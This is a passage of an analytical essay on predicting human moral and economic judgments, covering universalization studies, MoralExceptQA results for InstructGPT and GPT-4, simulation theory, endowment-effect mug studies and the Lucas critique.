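*When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) introduced MoralExceptQA, a set of test cases that includes questions about when someone may skip a queue. Of the people asked, 88% said a diabetic customer who urgently needs sugar may order without waiting, but only 5% said an airport passenger whose flight leaves in three hours may go to the front.

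Like the New Year's party, exceptions of this kind are a hard test for an outside predictor because they involve a familiar rule in a case that may be unfamiliar. Most people give the same answer, so disagreement among them can't excuse a wrong prediction. They often agree even about situations that none of them can have met. In another test case, a stranger will kill Hank's son unless Hank paints over a mural by his neighbour's daughter, and 87% of people said Hank may do it.

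### Three ways to judge a queue-jumper

A man eating soup at a deli drops his spoon and wants to ask the cashier for another without queueing. Psychologists have proposed several ways people might decide whether to let him.

People using outcome-based reasoning weigh gains and losses. The man who dropped his spoon gets to finish his soup, and five people wait a few seconds longer. Agreement-based reasoning involves asking whether the people in the queue would accept this. They probably would, since any of them might drop a spoon one day. Universalization involves asking what would happen if everyone felt free to do the same. The queue would hardly slow down if everyone who dropped a spoon went straight to the counter, but there would be no queue if everyone who wanted a sandwich did so.

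The boundaries between kinds of moral reasoning are not sharp. *Contractualist Moral Cognition* treats universalization as a kind of agreement-based reasoning, because universalizing resembles working out what everyone could agree to.

Agreement-based reasoning is easiest to write as a formula when money is involved. In milder versions of Hank's story, the stranger offers him money to damage the neighbour's property, and Hank could share the money with the neighbour. Kwon, Tenenbaum and Levine (2024), in *Neuro-Symbolic Models of Human Moral Judgment*, give this formula for the probability that people allow it:

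1/(1 + e^(−γ(offer − β·comp)))

Here comp is the cost of reversing the damage, and people are 50% likely to allow the act when the offer is β times that cost. With invented values of β = 2 and γ = 0.002, the probability that people allow the act is 86% if the stranger offers Hank $1,000 to paint a mailbox that costs $50 to restore. The probability falls to 2% if the stranger offers the same amount for breaking windows that cost $1,500 to replace.

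### The fishing lake

The three kinds of reasoning usually agree, so Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues looked for cases where only universalization condemns an act (*The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, 2020). They found such cases in threshold problems, where an act is harmless if a few people do it but disastrous if many do. In their main story, twenty vacationers fish in a lake, and a new hook lets each of them catch far more. A few people can use the hook safely, but if too many do, the fish die out. John wants to use the hook and knows that nobody else will.

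The universalization model compares two imaginary worlds, one where nobody uses the hook and one where everyone who would like to use it does:

P(acceptable) = 1/(1 + e^(τ(U(0) − U(nᵢ)) + β))

U(n) is how well things go for everyone if n people use the hook, and nᵢ is the number who would use it if they felt free to. The analyst fits τ, how much weight people give to the difference between the worlds, and β, their general leaning toward or against permission.

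Suppose that eight people are interested in using the hook, that up to four can use it without effect, and that seven users wipe out the fish. Let U be 0 if the fish survive and −1 if they are gone, and let τ = 2.5 and β = −1.5, which are invented values. The exponent is 2.5 × 1 − 1.5 = 1, so the model predicts that 27% of people will accept John's using the hook. If the lake can instead support ten users, eight would be safe, the exponent is −1.5, and the prediction rises to 82%. Only John will actually use the hook, so an outcome-based model compares U(0) with U(1) and predicts 82% in both cases.

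The experiments mostly followed this pattern. When none of the other vacationers wanted to use the hook, 76% of participants found it acceptable for John to use it. When all of them wanted to but had decided against it, 44% found it acceptable, although the actual consequences were the same. The others' restraint may have made participants think there was a norm against the hook. To check this, Levine and colleagues ran a version in which the others still held back but the fish were not in danger. Acceptance was 93% in that version, compared with 51% when the fish were in danger.

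They also tested whose welfare people consider. In a modified story, John runs a tour boat and wants to use a new motor oil that kills the fish if too many people use it. If everyone used it, the fishermen would lose out but John would not. Acceptance of John using the oil still fell, from 71% when others were uninterested in using it to 42% when they were interested, so participants were considering more than whether John's plan would defeat itself.

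But only a minority of participants reasoned this way. Levine and colleagues asked each person about six numbers of interested vacationers, and 55% accepted John's act every time while 18% always rejected it. Among the other 27%, acceptance dropped mainly where the number of interested people crossed the lake's limit, whether that limit was low or high. The researchers fitted the formula to this group alone, and it fitted better with other participants' estimates of the damage (AIC 609) than with the idealized version, in which no damage occurs until the limit is crossed (AIC 621).

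Choosing only people whose answers varied makes it easier to get a good fit, but it does not explain why the drop moved with the limit, since the fitted numbers were the same for both lakes. A bigger concern is that half of the 700 people recruited for this experiment failed questions about the story and were excluded, so the results describe careful readers. *How universal is universalization?* adds that the evidence had come only from English-speaking residents of the United States.

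Levine and colleagues also point out that a person must decide how to describe John's act before universalizing it, and the theory's formula does not determine which description to use. The act could be "using the hook", "using the hook on July 17" or "using the hook if your name is John", and the last can be universalized safely. The same choice arises at the deli, where the man with no spoon is also a man who wants something from the cashier. Many descriptions fit one act, just as many rules fit one set of fines.

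### Judgments about real queues and simulated ones

In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) asked 301 people about 25 reasons for jumping a queue at a deli, a bathroom or airport security. Participants also estimated how each act would affect the people waiting and the person who jumped, and how it would affect everyone if all those in the same situation did it.

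No simple rule matched the answers. One possible rule was that people may skip the queue unless they want what the others are queueing for. This rule allows skipping to get a new spoon and forbids skipping to buy another soda, but it would produce near-unanimous answers, and the observed approval rates were spread between the extremes. The verdicts correlated most strongly with estimates of what would happen if everyone did the same. This is consistent with universalization, but people who already disapprove of an act may also more readily imagine it ending badly. Asking for the estimates before or after the verdicts made no detectable difference to the verdicts.

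The team then built a theory-based model with three layers: where the person is and why she wants to jump, how this affects people, and whether it is acceptable. One version, SEP-Table, stores the most common verdict for each combination of circumstances and estimated effects. SEP-Table and XGBoost, a popular form of gradient boosting, both predicted 78.7% of held-out answers correctly. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2025) nevertheless say, in a short summary with the same title, that the model outperforms standard machine learning. SEP-Table's advantage was its training time, 22 milliseconds against 109 for XGBoost. The researchers do not report keeping whole scenarios out of the training data, so the models had probably learned from other people's answers to the same 25 scenarios, and the tie does not show how well they predict judgments of new ones.

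In a different experiment, Kwon, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *When it is not out of line to get out of line*, showed people 39 video game scenes in which eight characters queue for water and one leaves the line to reach it sooner. The researchers did not tell participants what would happen if everyone left the line. They calculated this with a program in which every character takes the shortest path to the water, treats the others as obstacles and replans at each step. If everyone leaves the line in an open field with a wide pond, all eight get their water faster. If they do so on a map with one narrow path to a well, they block one another.

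In one narrow-path scene, participants judged the queue-jumper's act wrong even though it raised the group's overall welfare and hardly harmed anyone. Across all 39 scenes, predictions from a regression on four measures of the actual outcome correlated at 0.84 with people's average judgments. Adding the simulated result of everyone leaving the line raised the correlation to 0.89 and lowered the AIC from 326 to 314, so people appear to combine universalization with outcomes. But the researchers fitted and scored the regression on the same 39 scenes, and with five predictors, it might do worse on new ones.

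### MoralExceptQA and the first language models

MoralExceptQA has 148 scenarios about three rules. Sixty-six concern queues and 54 concern Hank's neighbour. The other 28 concern a rule Jin and colleagues invented, which forbids jumping into a summer camp's pool with a big splash ("cannonballing"). In some versions the splashing would ruin children's artwork, and in others the noise would distract an art class. The task is to predict whether most people would allow the rule to be broken. Most people allowed it in 39% of the scenarios.

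Jin and colleagues had InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, read the scenario and give a verdict. They also tested it with a method based on theory, which they call MoralCoT, for moral chain of thought. The model first answered questions about what the rule is for, whether the act defeats that purpose, and who would gain or lose. The researchers included each answer in the next prompt, then asked for a verdict in light of all the answers.

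The main measure, F1, penalizes a model for neglecting either verdict. It combines the share of the model's "yes" answers that are correct with the share of true "yes" cases it finds. It then does the same for "no" and averages the two results, weighting each by how common that verdict is. A program that always answers "no" is right 61% of the time but has an F1 of only 46.

| Rule | Always "no" | InstructGPT | InstructGPT with MoralCoT |
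| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Queues | 33 | 42 | 62 |
| Neighbour's property | 71 | 70 | 71 |
| Camp pool | 33 | 50 | 54 |
| All scenarios | 46 | 54 | 64 |

Delphi++, a version of Delphi trained on 200,000 more situations, scored 58 overall, so its training on everyday conduct did not help it much with exceptions.

The gain from theory is smaller than the F1 scores suggest. Accuracy rose only from 64.4% to 66.0%, or from about 95 correct scenarios to 98. The main change was in the kind of error. InstructGPT alone almost always erred by sticking to the rule, whereas with MoralCoT a third of its errors came from allowing exceptions that people would not. Nearly all of the improvement came from the scenarios about queues. On the pool rule, the only one made up for the study, the gain was about 4 points, well within the variation between prompt wordings.

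InstructGPT also answered the theory's questions poorly, scoring below random guessing when Jin and colleagues asked it about the purpose of a rule. Its explanations usually cited the rule without accounting for the new circumstances. For example, its answers ruled out children jumping into the pool even on a day with no art class. MoralCoT prompted the model to consider the relevant questions, but this was of limited use when the model could not answer them.

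### Theory with a stronger model

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, needed little of this help to predict people's answers. Kwon and colleagues tested it on the same cases and also used it in three hybrid models. In the first, GPT-4 listed morally relevant features and rated each scenario on them, and a linear regression used the ratings to predict people's answers. The second used features from moral psychology instead, such as how much the child needed to jump. The third used the same features as the second but replaced the regression with a formula from the theory wherever one existed.

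| Method | F1 | Accuracy | Average distance from people's "yes" rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 alone | 83.2 | 84.3% | 29 points |
| GPT-4 with MoralCoT | 67.0 | 72.1% | 37 points |
| GPT-4's features, regression | 83.6 | 83.3% | 10 points |
| Theory's features, regression | 84.3 | 84.1% | 10 points |
| Theory's features and formulas | 84.3 | 84.1% | 11 points |
| Same, with features rated by people | 88.3 | 88.1% | 8 points |

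Kwon and colleagues describe the best hybrid F1, 84.34, as almost 20 points above the previous record, set by InstructGPT with MoralCoT. But GPT-4 alone scored only about one point below that hybrid, and its score varied by about four points with the wording of the prompt. The hybrids were no more accurate than GPT-4. The hybrids' published accuracies also correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 126, not 148, which suggests that they and GPT-4 were not tested on exactly the same scenarios.

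The hybrids were much better than GPT-4 by itself at predicting what share of people would allow an exception, which matters to anyone who needs to know whether the exception is controversial. The regression on GPT-4's own features did equally well, so theory was not the main reason. Two of the hybrids learned from people's actual percentages, which GPT-4 by itself had to predict without that data. The paper's main text doesn't describe holding any scenarios back from the regressions, so part of this advantage may come from fitting the test data.

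MoralCoT, one way of applying theory, had helped InstructGPT but lowered GPT-4's F1 by 16 points. One possible reason is that a mistake in an intermediate answer can mislead a model that would have reached the right verdict directly. As with the hybrid models for gambles, theory contributed less once the learning method had better resources.

GPT-4 predicted people's judgments of the fishing story much better when combined with a theory of how people make them. GPT-4 alone gave the majority's verdict in only half of the cases, and its answers did not vary with the number of interested people or the lake's limit. When Kwon and colleagues had GPT-4 estimate the consequences and put its estimates into the universalization formula, every verdict matched the majority's, and the average distance from people's "yes" rate fell from 44 points to 13. The test favoured the formula, because Levine's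 team had developed it on these same stories. Still, the result shows that GPT-4 could supply the facts a judgment depends on even though, on its own, it did not combine them as people do.

The contrast probably arises because published text contains many remarks about emergencies and queues, but few verdicts that depend on whether the number of hypothetical fishermen exceeds a limit. If so, theory helps a strong predictor most when the verdict requires a calculation that people rarely write down.

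The remaining error arose partly because GPT-4 was too literal. It estimated no harm to the lake until the stated limit was reached, whereas people expected slight harm before then. When people's estimates replaced GPT-4's in the formula, the average distance fell to 6 points. A predictor of moral judgment has to use the consequences that people expect, even when its own estimates are more accurate.

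### Newer models and unfamiliar presentations

Models have become far more capable since GPT-4, but they may not be better at predicting when people will allow exceptions, because training for correct answers can make a model's responses less like people's. Telling more recent models to simulate a bargain still improved their answers, but that test measured agreement with a moral ideal, not with people's verdicts.

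Wu, Ren and colleagues (2023) found that as the stakes of a dilemma rose, people relied less on a general rule and more on effortful reasoning, but the evidence that language models did the same was mixed. A predictor tested only on low-stakes cases, such as spilled soup and short delays, could therefore miss the point at which people stop applying the rule and start thinking about the case.

Short test cases also make it easier for a predictor to find the relevant facts. The deli scenario mentions that the customer is diabetic and urgently needs sugar, and almost nothing else. MINT Research's *Language Model Moral Competence* describes a 2025 study by Kilov and colleagues in which language models generally scored higher than people without training in ethics on standard moral scenarios. But on new scenarios that buried the relevant facts among irrelevant ones, several models scored significantly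 lower than people. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, became much worse at identifying the relevant facts. The study scored the quality of moral reasoning, not the prediction of verdicts, but a predictor that overlooks the customer's diabetes will probably get the verdict wrong.

### Whether a published exception is still new

Jin and colleagues designed their scenarios to be unlikely to appear in any model's training data, then posted them all online with people's answers in October 2022. Kwon and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 from March 2023, so there was little time for the answers to enter its training data, although some of the queue and property scenarios had appeared in earlier papers. The training data of later models may include the scenarios, the answers and discussions of both.

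The model's training data may also have included the theory. Papers on universalization explain that people ask what would happen if everyone felt free to act, and they report where acceptance drops in the fishing story. A model that learned this could correctly predict judgments about new threshold problems without having seen them. That would be real generalization, but it would make the comparison between a theory-based model and a theory-free one meaningless, because the supposedly theory-free model would contain the theory too.

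Jin and colleagues made up the pool rule, gave it a purpose, varied who would gain or lose, and asked 149 people for their judgments. Other researchers could keep the test novel by repeating this with a new rule for each generation of models. They could also keep the answers private until the predictions are in, as the organizers of the 2018 gambling competition did. They should vary how the story presents the relevant facts too, since a new rule in the old format would still show the predictor which facts matter.

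## When running the same process predicts better, and when it does not

In the fishing story, the same universalization formula predicted people's verdicts better when it used people's own estimates of the damage than when it used GPT-4's. This is a problem for premise 3, that a simulator's answers change as the person's do because it runs the same process.

To separate the possible errors, write a person's judgment as f(x, s). Here f is the process that produces the judgment, x is the case as she understands it, and s is her state, such as her mood, her needs or what she owns. A simulator computes f̂(x̂, ŝ), where the hats mark its own versions of these. Its error is

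f̂(x̂, ŝ) − f(x, s) = [f̂(x̂, ŝ) − f(x̂, ŝ)] + [f(x̂, ŝ) − f(x, ŝ)] + [f(x, ŝ) − f(x, s)].

The first bracket is the error from running the wrong process, the second is the error from misunderstanding the case, and the third is the error from assuming the wrong state. A simulator that runs exactly the right process eliminates only the first error. Goldman's requirement that the simulator and target start from relevantly similar states covers the other two.

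### A mug with two prices

Van Boven, Dunning and Loewenstein (2000), in *Egocentric Empathy Gaps Between Owners and Buyers*, gave Cornell University travel mugs to 31 students and asked them the lowest price at which they would sell. Another 30 students, who had no mug, stated the highest price they would pay. Owners asked for $5.40 on average and buyers offered $1.56, a difference known as the endowment effect. Each group also guessed the average price in the other group.

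Let s be 1 for someone who owns the mug and 0 for someone who does not. The two average prices then fit

f(mug, s) = 1.56 + 3.84s.

A buyer who fully imagined owning the mug would set s to 1 and predict the owners' price of $5.40. Buyers guessed $4.06 on average, which corresponds to s = 0.65. Owners guessed that buyers would pay $2.93, which corresponds to s = 0.36. Both groups' guesses were about 65% of the way from their own price to the other group's.

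Suppose one buyer also mistakes the mug for a cheaper one, worth $1.00 to her if she doesn't own it. She guesses 1.00 + 3.84 × 0.65, or $3.50, which is $1.90 too low. Her process is right, but misunderstanding the case accounts for $0.56 of the error and being in the wrong state accounts for the other $1.34.

Van Boven and colleagues repeated the study with 43 other students. They offered half of them $2 for a guess within 50 cents of the true average, and had some students guess before stating their own price. Neither change made the guesses significantly more accurate.

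| | First study | Second study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Owners' average price | $5.40 | $6.37 |
| Buyers' guess at it | $4.06 | $4.39 |
| Buyers' average price | $1.56 | $1.85 |
| Owners' guess at it | $2.93 | $3.93 |

A crude outside predictor that repeated the first study's average prices would have been more accurate than the students in the second study. It would have missed the owners' price by $0.97 and the buyers' by $0.29, while the students missed by $1.98 and $2.08. But this was an easy task, because both studies used the same kind of mug at the same university. The same method could not predict prices for an object that nobody had yet sold.

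The students' guesses were still informative because they were wrong in a regular way. Buyers in the second study guessed that owners would ask for $2.54 more than they themselves would pay. If buyers always cover 65% of the distance between their own price and the owners' price, the full distance is $2.54/0.65, or $3.91, and the predicted price is $5.76, which is $0.61 too low. The same correction reduces the owners' error to $0.77. A researcher could try this hybrid on a new object, but it assumes that people would cover the same fraction of the distance there, and in the second study they covered only about 55%.

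### Predicting thoughts by thinking about their subject

Simulation looks much better when the judgment depends on the subject matter and hardly at all on the judge's state. Stich and Nichols (1997) give an example in *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation*. Stich wants to predict what answer Nichols will get when he adds 123, 456 and 789 on paper. The obvious method is to do the sum himself and predict 1,368. He needs no record of Nichols's earlier sums and no theory of how people add. The method works equally well for numbers that neither of them has added before.

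Heal (1994), in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, builds a general argument on this kind of case. She argues that knowing about bank rates helps someone predict another person's thoughts about bank rates, which it would not do if thinking about thoughts were a separate skill from thinking about their objects. She holds that thinking about thoughts extends the ability to think about their objects, so anyone who can reason about a subject can use the same ability to predict how others will reason about it.

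Heal allows that people may know some general truths about minds, such as that beliefs and desires tend to lead to action. But these truths aren't enough to predict what a person with three particular beliefs and one particular desire will conclude. A theory that could predict this would have to specify which background facts matter in every case and what happens when other things are not equal, and researchers have found such a theory extremely hard to write down. Heal doubts that people already know one without realizing it, when they could simply think the matter through themselves.

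Running the same process as the people being predicted helps in new cases. Suppose the noisy party on New Year's Eve turns out to be for a neighbour's ninetieth birthday. No earlier case in the noise file mentions a birthday, but a person can consider whether it matters and expect others to reach a similar view.

Gordon's version adds that the predictor must adjust for differences between herself and the other person before making a pretend decision on that person's behalf. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, simulation theorists treat making no adjustment as the default, and adjusting is hard because the predictor has to keep her own preferences from influencing the decision. Simulation theory therefore predicts egocentric errors, in which people attribute too much of their own state to others, as they did in the guesses about mugs.

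The method also depends on the two minds working alike. If Nichols always forgets to carry, he will get 1,258, and Stich, who adds correctly, will mispredict his answer. An outside predictor that had seen ten of Nichols's sums might have detected the habit.

### The argument from error

People's mistakes in predicting one another have been the main evidence against simulation theory. Stich and Nichols reason that gaps in a person's knowledge of psychology should lead to mistakes if she predicts decisions using a theory, but not if she runs her own decision process on the right inputs. They therefore looked for psychological effects that surprise people.

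Stich and Nichols cite a study by Loewenstein and Adler (1995) in which people examined a mug, imagined owning it and named the lowest price they would accept for it. When the experimenters gave them the same kind of mug shortly afterwards, the participants asked for more than they had predicted. The simulator and the target were the same person, so a difference in f can hardly explain the error. Stich and Nichols also cite a lottery study by Langer (1975), in which people who chose their own ticket wanted more money for it than people who were handed one. Observers who watched a video of one situation or the other didn't predict the difference. Other researchers have questioned whether Langer's finding can be replicated, so the mug study is better evidence.

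Saxe (2005), in *Against simulation*, adds that the direction of an error is informative. Someone who predicts where a rubber ring will land by sending a toy ring down a model slide will make errors, but they will scatter around the right answer. People who rely on a false theory of motion err in one direction. She describes two studies in which errors about minds were systematic in this way:

- A child and an adult watched someone move a bead into a bag from a dish of red and green beads. Only the child knew that the bead was green. Asked what colour the adult thought it was, most four-year-olds said red.
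- Husbands and wives rated their own responsibility for good and bad events in the marriage, then predicted each other's ratings. People took about as much credit for bad events as for good ones, but predicted that their spouse would claim more of the good and less of the bad.

Both errors fit mistaken beliefs about minds, such as that ignorant people get things wrong or that other people are self-serving. Neither error is egocentric, because a child who failed to set aside her own knowledge would have said green, and a wife who projected her own attitude onto her husband would have expected him to be even-handed.

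A simulation theorist can reply that the process was right and the inputs were wrong. This reply works well for egocentric errors, as Saxe accepts, but she argues that for the bead and the marriage the theorist must also explain why the inputs were wrong in just this way. The natural explanation is that people use beliefs about minds to choose the inputs, which makes the account a hybrid of simulation and theory. *Defending simulation theory against the argument from error* disputes this and offers simulationist explanations of several of the systematic errors. But Saxe's conclusion is hard to avoid when predictors differ from the people they are predicting, because they need some way to decide which differences to adjust for.

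As Stich and Nichols report it, Heal's reply is that simulation can predict only thoughts that follow rationally or intelligibly from the pretend beliefs and desires. Owning a mug does not make it a better mug, so someone pretending to own one would not reason her way to an owner's extra attachment to it. On this view, the mug studies test simulation on a kind of case it was never supposed to predict.

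Stich and Nichols object that this notion of rationality is adjusted to fit the results. Suppose Mr Crane and Mr Tees both reach the airport half an hour after their flights were due to leave. Mr Crane's flight left on time, while Mr Tees's was delayed and left five minutes ago. In an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky, 96% of people said Mr Tees would be more upset, and they are probably right. Yet his extra distress seems no more rational than an owner's attachment to a mug. If the only difference is that people can predict one and not the other, restricting the account to rational responses does not explain why.

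They propose keeping the restriction and dropping rationality. Some mental processes respond to imagined inputs as well as real ones, others only to real ones, and experiments have to show which. This is more plausible, but it weakens premise 3 considerably. Nobody can then assume that a simulator will follow a person's judgment in a new case just because both have the same kind of mind.

### Imagining ownership and having it

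The argument from error is relevant to premise 3 only if the people who made the errors were simulating. If they were applying a mistaken theory, their errors are evidence against that theory, and someone who actually simulated might still have predicted correctly. Later studies by Van Boven and colleagues help to show which of the two people were doing in the mug experiments.

In one experiment, some students acted as agents, each with $10 to buy a mug from an owner. An agent made one offer and kept whatever was left if the owner accepted. Offers averaged $4.92, but owners wanted an average of $6.83, and only 19% of offers succeeded. The agents earned an average of 75 cents, but would have earned $2.15 if they had offered $6.50 every time.

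In the next study, half of the agents first imagined being an owner and stated the price they would want. They said $5.45 on average, while real owners wanted $7.38. These agents' offers were no higher than those of agents who had not done this exercise. Their imagined prices correlated closely with their offers (0.74), as one would expect if they based their offers on how they thought they would feel.

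Finally, the researchers gave some agents a mug before asking them to buy one for someone else. These agents offered $6.24, compared with $5.36 for agents without a mug. The price they imagined wanting as an owner was also higher, at $5.91 compared with $5.06. Being given a mug does not teach people a theory of ownership, so the improvement suggests that they were using their own state as a model. This also fits a result from the first study, in which students who had learned about the endowment effect in class guessed no better than the others, though the researchers had not checked what those students remembered.

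So at least part of the error about mugs was an error of simulation, specifically in s. Stich and Nichols distinguish imagining a situation from entering it, and note that only entering it is an uncontroversial way to predict others. Here, even entering it did not fully correct the error. The agents with mugs still imagined wanting less than the $6.83 or $7.38 that owners in the earlier studies had asked for. Their direct guesses at an owner's price rose by only 45 cents, which could be due to chance.

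### When a stranger's report does better

Another way to avoid imagining a state is to ask someone who has been in it. *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (Gilbert and colleagues, 2009) tested this with women about to have a five-minute speed date. Some first saw the man's profile and photograph, and others saw only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him. Each woman predicted her own enjoyment and was then shown the information she hadn't seen, so all of them had the same information before the date. According to National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*, the other woman's report halved the gap between predicted and actual enjoyment.

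The first experiment included only 25 women, but a second tested 88 students, who predicted how they would feel about an evaluation by their peers. A stranger's report again led to better predictions than information about the event.

In this case, outside information beat simulation, even though the simulator was predicting her own enjoyment. The winning method was about as simple as an outside predictor can be, since it copied one past answer from one other person. It used no theory of enjoyment and no facts about the man, but it works only if someone has already met him. In terms of f(x, s), the stranger had run a slightly different f on the real x in a real state, while the woman with the photograph had run her own f on an imagined date.

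Copying another person's reaction predicts well only if people react alike. Suppose women's enjoyment of a speed date with the same man has a variance of σ², and their reactions are otherwise unrelated. Using one woman's rating to predict another's then has an expected squared error of 2σ². With an invented standard deviation of 15 points on a 100-point scale, the typical error is about 21 points, which is better than imagining the date if predictions made that way are typically off by 30. With a standard deviation of 30 points, the typical error is about 42, and imagining the date is more accurate. Gilbert expects people to rank human experiences in much the same order, but he concedes in Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010) that another person's answer is little help with a question such as "What's your favorite number?" Moral questions that divide a population are more like that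 question than like predicting enjoyment of a speed date.

Researchers can also improve the simulation itself. Walsh and Ayton (2009) describe studies by Ubel and colleagues of how people imagine living with poor health. People exaggerate how unhappy they would be, partly because they forget that they would adapt. Exercises that drew attention to adaptation reduced this exaggeration. The exercises are an example of Saxe's hybrid, in which a piece of theory corrects the inputs to a simulation.

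### Language models trained on formulas for belief

Researchers who build a simulator can, at least in principle, choose which processes it runs, while people who imagine themselves in another's place can't choose which of their own mental processes to run. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained language models to change their beliefs according to formulas from psychology and economics. The models read evidence from trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, in three rounds and stated how likely the defendant was to be guilty.

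One formula, Grether's, changes the odds of guilt like this:

new odds = (old odds)^α × (strength of evidence)^β

The strength of evidence is the probability of the evidence if the defendant is guilty divided by its probability if he is innocent. With α = β = 1, this is Bayes' rule, the standard for rational updating. Suppose a court starts with a 20% probability of guilt (odds of 0.25) and hears evidence that is six times as likely if the defendant is guilty. Bayes' rule gives odds of 1.5, or 60%. A court that underreacts to the evidence, with β = 0.5, reaches 38%, and one that gives too little weight to its starting belief, with α = 0.5, reaches 75%.

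The researchers also used two other formulas. One mixes the old belief with the Bayesian one in fixed proportions. The other describes motivated updating, in which a person trades accuracy against staying close to a belief she favours. During training, a model's reward was 1 minus the distance between the probability it gave and the formula's. A model that gave 50% when the formula gave 60% would get a reward of 0.9.

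Large models could roughly follow the formulas from written instructions alone, but small ones couldn't, so Cheng and colleagues trained three small models, with seven or eight billion parameters each, and tested whether they could follow formulas with unfamiliar parameter values. Training on a mixture of formulas reduced the average error by 26.5%. But judging by the published ranges, probably only about a third of the test cases used values outside the training ranges. Training drew α and β from between 0 and 2, which covers the test values for Grether's formula.

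A harder test used models trained only on Grether's formula and asked them to follow the others. These are the average distances from the correct belief, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Model | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.281 | 0.226 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.260 | 0.245 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.255 | 0.183 |

The trained models did best on Bayes' rule, less well on the fixed mixture and worst on motivated updating. Bayes' rule was close to what they had trained on, since it is Grether's formula with both parameters set to 1, in the middle of the training range. The other two formulas differed from Grether's, and the models did worse on the one that differed more. Training a simulator on one process therefore gives only limited protection against prediction errors if people switch to another.

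These errors all measure distance from a formula, and a model could follow a formula perfectly without resembling any person. Cheng and colleagues made one comparison with real decisions, in which they fitted Grether's formula to the verdicts in each of 446 court sessions and put the fitted numbers into the language models' instructions. The stronger models then matched the real verdicts about 5% to 9% better than when they were given only a persona description. The paper's main text doesn't describe keeping any verdicts out of the fitting, so part of this gain may come from information the fitted numbers carry about those same verdicts.

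Language models also bring their own biases to the process they simulate. Even when Cheng and colleagues told models to follow Bayes' rule, the order of the evidence affected their judgments, though it should make no difference. This is an error in f, and a researcher who assumed that a model runs whatever process its instructions describe could miss it.

### The conditions for premise 3

Premise 3 is reasonable where the following conditions hold, at least approximately:

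- The simulator and the person use the same process for this kind of judgment, and the simulator's version responds to imagined inputs as it does to real ones.
- The simulator understands the case as the person does, including any mistakes she makes about it.
- The simulator can reproduce the person's state, or the judgment depends little on that state.
- Small errors in the case or the state do not tip the judgment from one verdict to another.

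Adding three numbers meets all of these conditions for most pairs of adults. Judging the party with everyone's consent probably does too, because the relevant facts are public and hunger would change few people's verdicts. The mug case fails the third condition. It may also fail the first when buyer and owner come from different cultures, since *For Whom Is Parting With Possessions More Painful?* found a smaller endowment effect among East Asians than among Westerners.

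BEAST gives too much weight to average payoffs on HAB22. This may be a failure of the first condition, and if it is, an engineer can't fix it by describing the gambles more accurately.

Even when the conditions hold, a simulator may not predict better than an outside predictor. If someone similar has already faced the same case, that person's answer may predict better than simulation, as it did for the speed dates. Simulation has the clearest advantage when nobody has faced the case and people would reach a verdict by thinking about its subject.

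A person running a simulation can't always tell from the simulation itself whether the conditions hold. In Gilbert and colleagues' experiments, both the participants and independent judges believed that information about the event would lead to better predictions than a stranger's report. They learned they were wrong only when someone compared the predictions with what people actually felt.

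## Predicting judgments under conditions that have not occurred

A speed date lasts five minutes, so Gilbert and colleagues could soon compare each prediction with what the woman felt. Economists, however, often have to predict how people will respond to conditions that nobody has experienced yet, some of which will never occur.

### Three meanings of "counterfactual"

The phrase "counterfactual judgment" covers answers to three different questions. For the town with the noise rule, they might be:

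- **A hypothetical case:** would a resident say the hosts acted wrongly if everyone within earshot had agreed to the party?
- **A changed policy or environment:** how would residents judge late noise if the town had never had a ten o'clock rule?
- **A changed judge:** what would this resident say if she worked nights and slept in the afternoon?

The hypothetical case is the only one in which a researcher can check a prediction by asking the judge. The party is imaginary, but the resident is real and already lives under the conditions the prediction assumes, so her verdict on the description is the judgment that the predictor was supposed to predict. She might say something else if the party were actually keeping her awake.

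If the researcher asks how she would judge noise in a town without the rule, she can only offer a forecast. Her expectations and her neighbours' habits come from a town that has the rule. To check the prediction, someone would have to abolish the rule, preferably in several towns chosen at random, and see how people's judgments changed.

When a prediction is about how someone would judge if she were different, that changed judge is not available to ask. Experimenters can make small changes to people, as Van Boven and colleagues did by handing out mugs, and compare randomly assigned groups. This shows the average effect of a change, but not what one person would have said at the same moment with and without it. Many changes, such as a different childhood, are impossible to test by experiment. Predicting what a person would conclude after more thought also involves a changed judge, although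 an experimenter can give her time to think.

### The Lucas critique

The economist Robert Lucas made the standard argument about changed policies in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976). People choose their responses in light of the policy they live under, so any pattern in those responses depends partly on that policy and can change under a new one.

Suppose a shop sells coffee at $10 a bag but cuts the price to $8 every fourth week. It has 100 customers, who each drink one bag a week. Sixty of them buy a bag every week, and the other forty wait for the sale and buy four bags at once. The shop sells 60 bags in a normal week and 220 in a sale week (60 + 4 × 40).

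An outside predictor trained on these sales will learn to predict sales of 220 bags at a price of $8, and it will pass any held-out test drawn from the same years. The owner then makes $8 the permanent price, so customers no longer have a reason to stock up. Each customer buys one bag a week, and the shop sells 100 bags, less than half the predicted number. A model of customers as people who drink a bag a week and can store coffee would have predicted 100.

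If the data record only today's price, this is a concept shift, because people respond differently to the same $8 price. Adding next week's expected price makes it a covariate shift, but the old data still don't show how people would respond, because they include no consecutive weeks at $8.

Lucas criticized the large statistical models that governments used to compare economic policies. The best-known example of the mistake concerns the Phillips curve, a pattern in which higher inflation went with lower unemployment. If a government accepted more inflation in order to lower unemployment, the pattern could disappear once people expected the higher inflation and took it into account. Lucas thought this problem rarely mattered for short-term forecasts but was fundamental when economists used the same models to compare policies.

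The critique shows that a pattern can break, but not whether it will or by how much. If only two of the hundred customers had been stocking up, the shop would have sold 106 bags in a sale week, and the prediction for a permanent $8 price would have been only 6% too high. How far people have adapted to the old policy has to be measured.

Theory-based models are also vulnerable if their fitted parameters depend on the policy, as the learning rates in Eckstein and colleagues' study depended on the task. Lucas's critique encouraged economists to build structural models, in which they estimate things that the policy should not change, such as people's preferences, and derive from them what people would choose under the new policy.

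### Forecasting ridership before the trains ran

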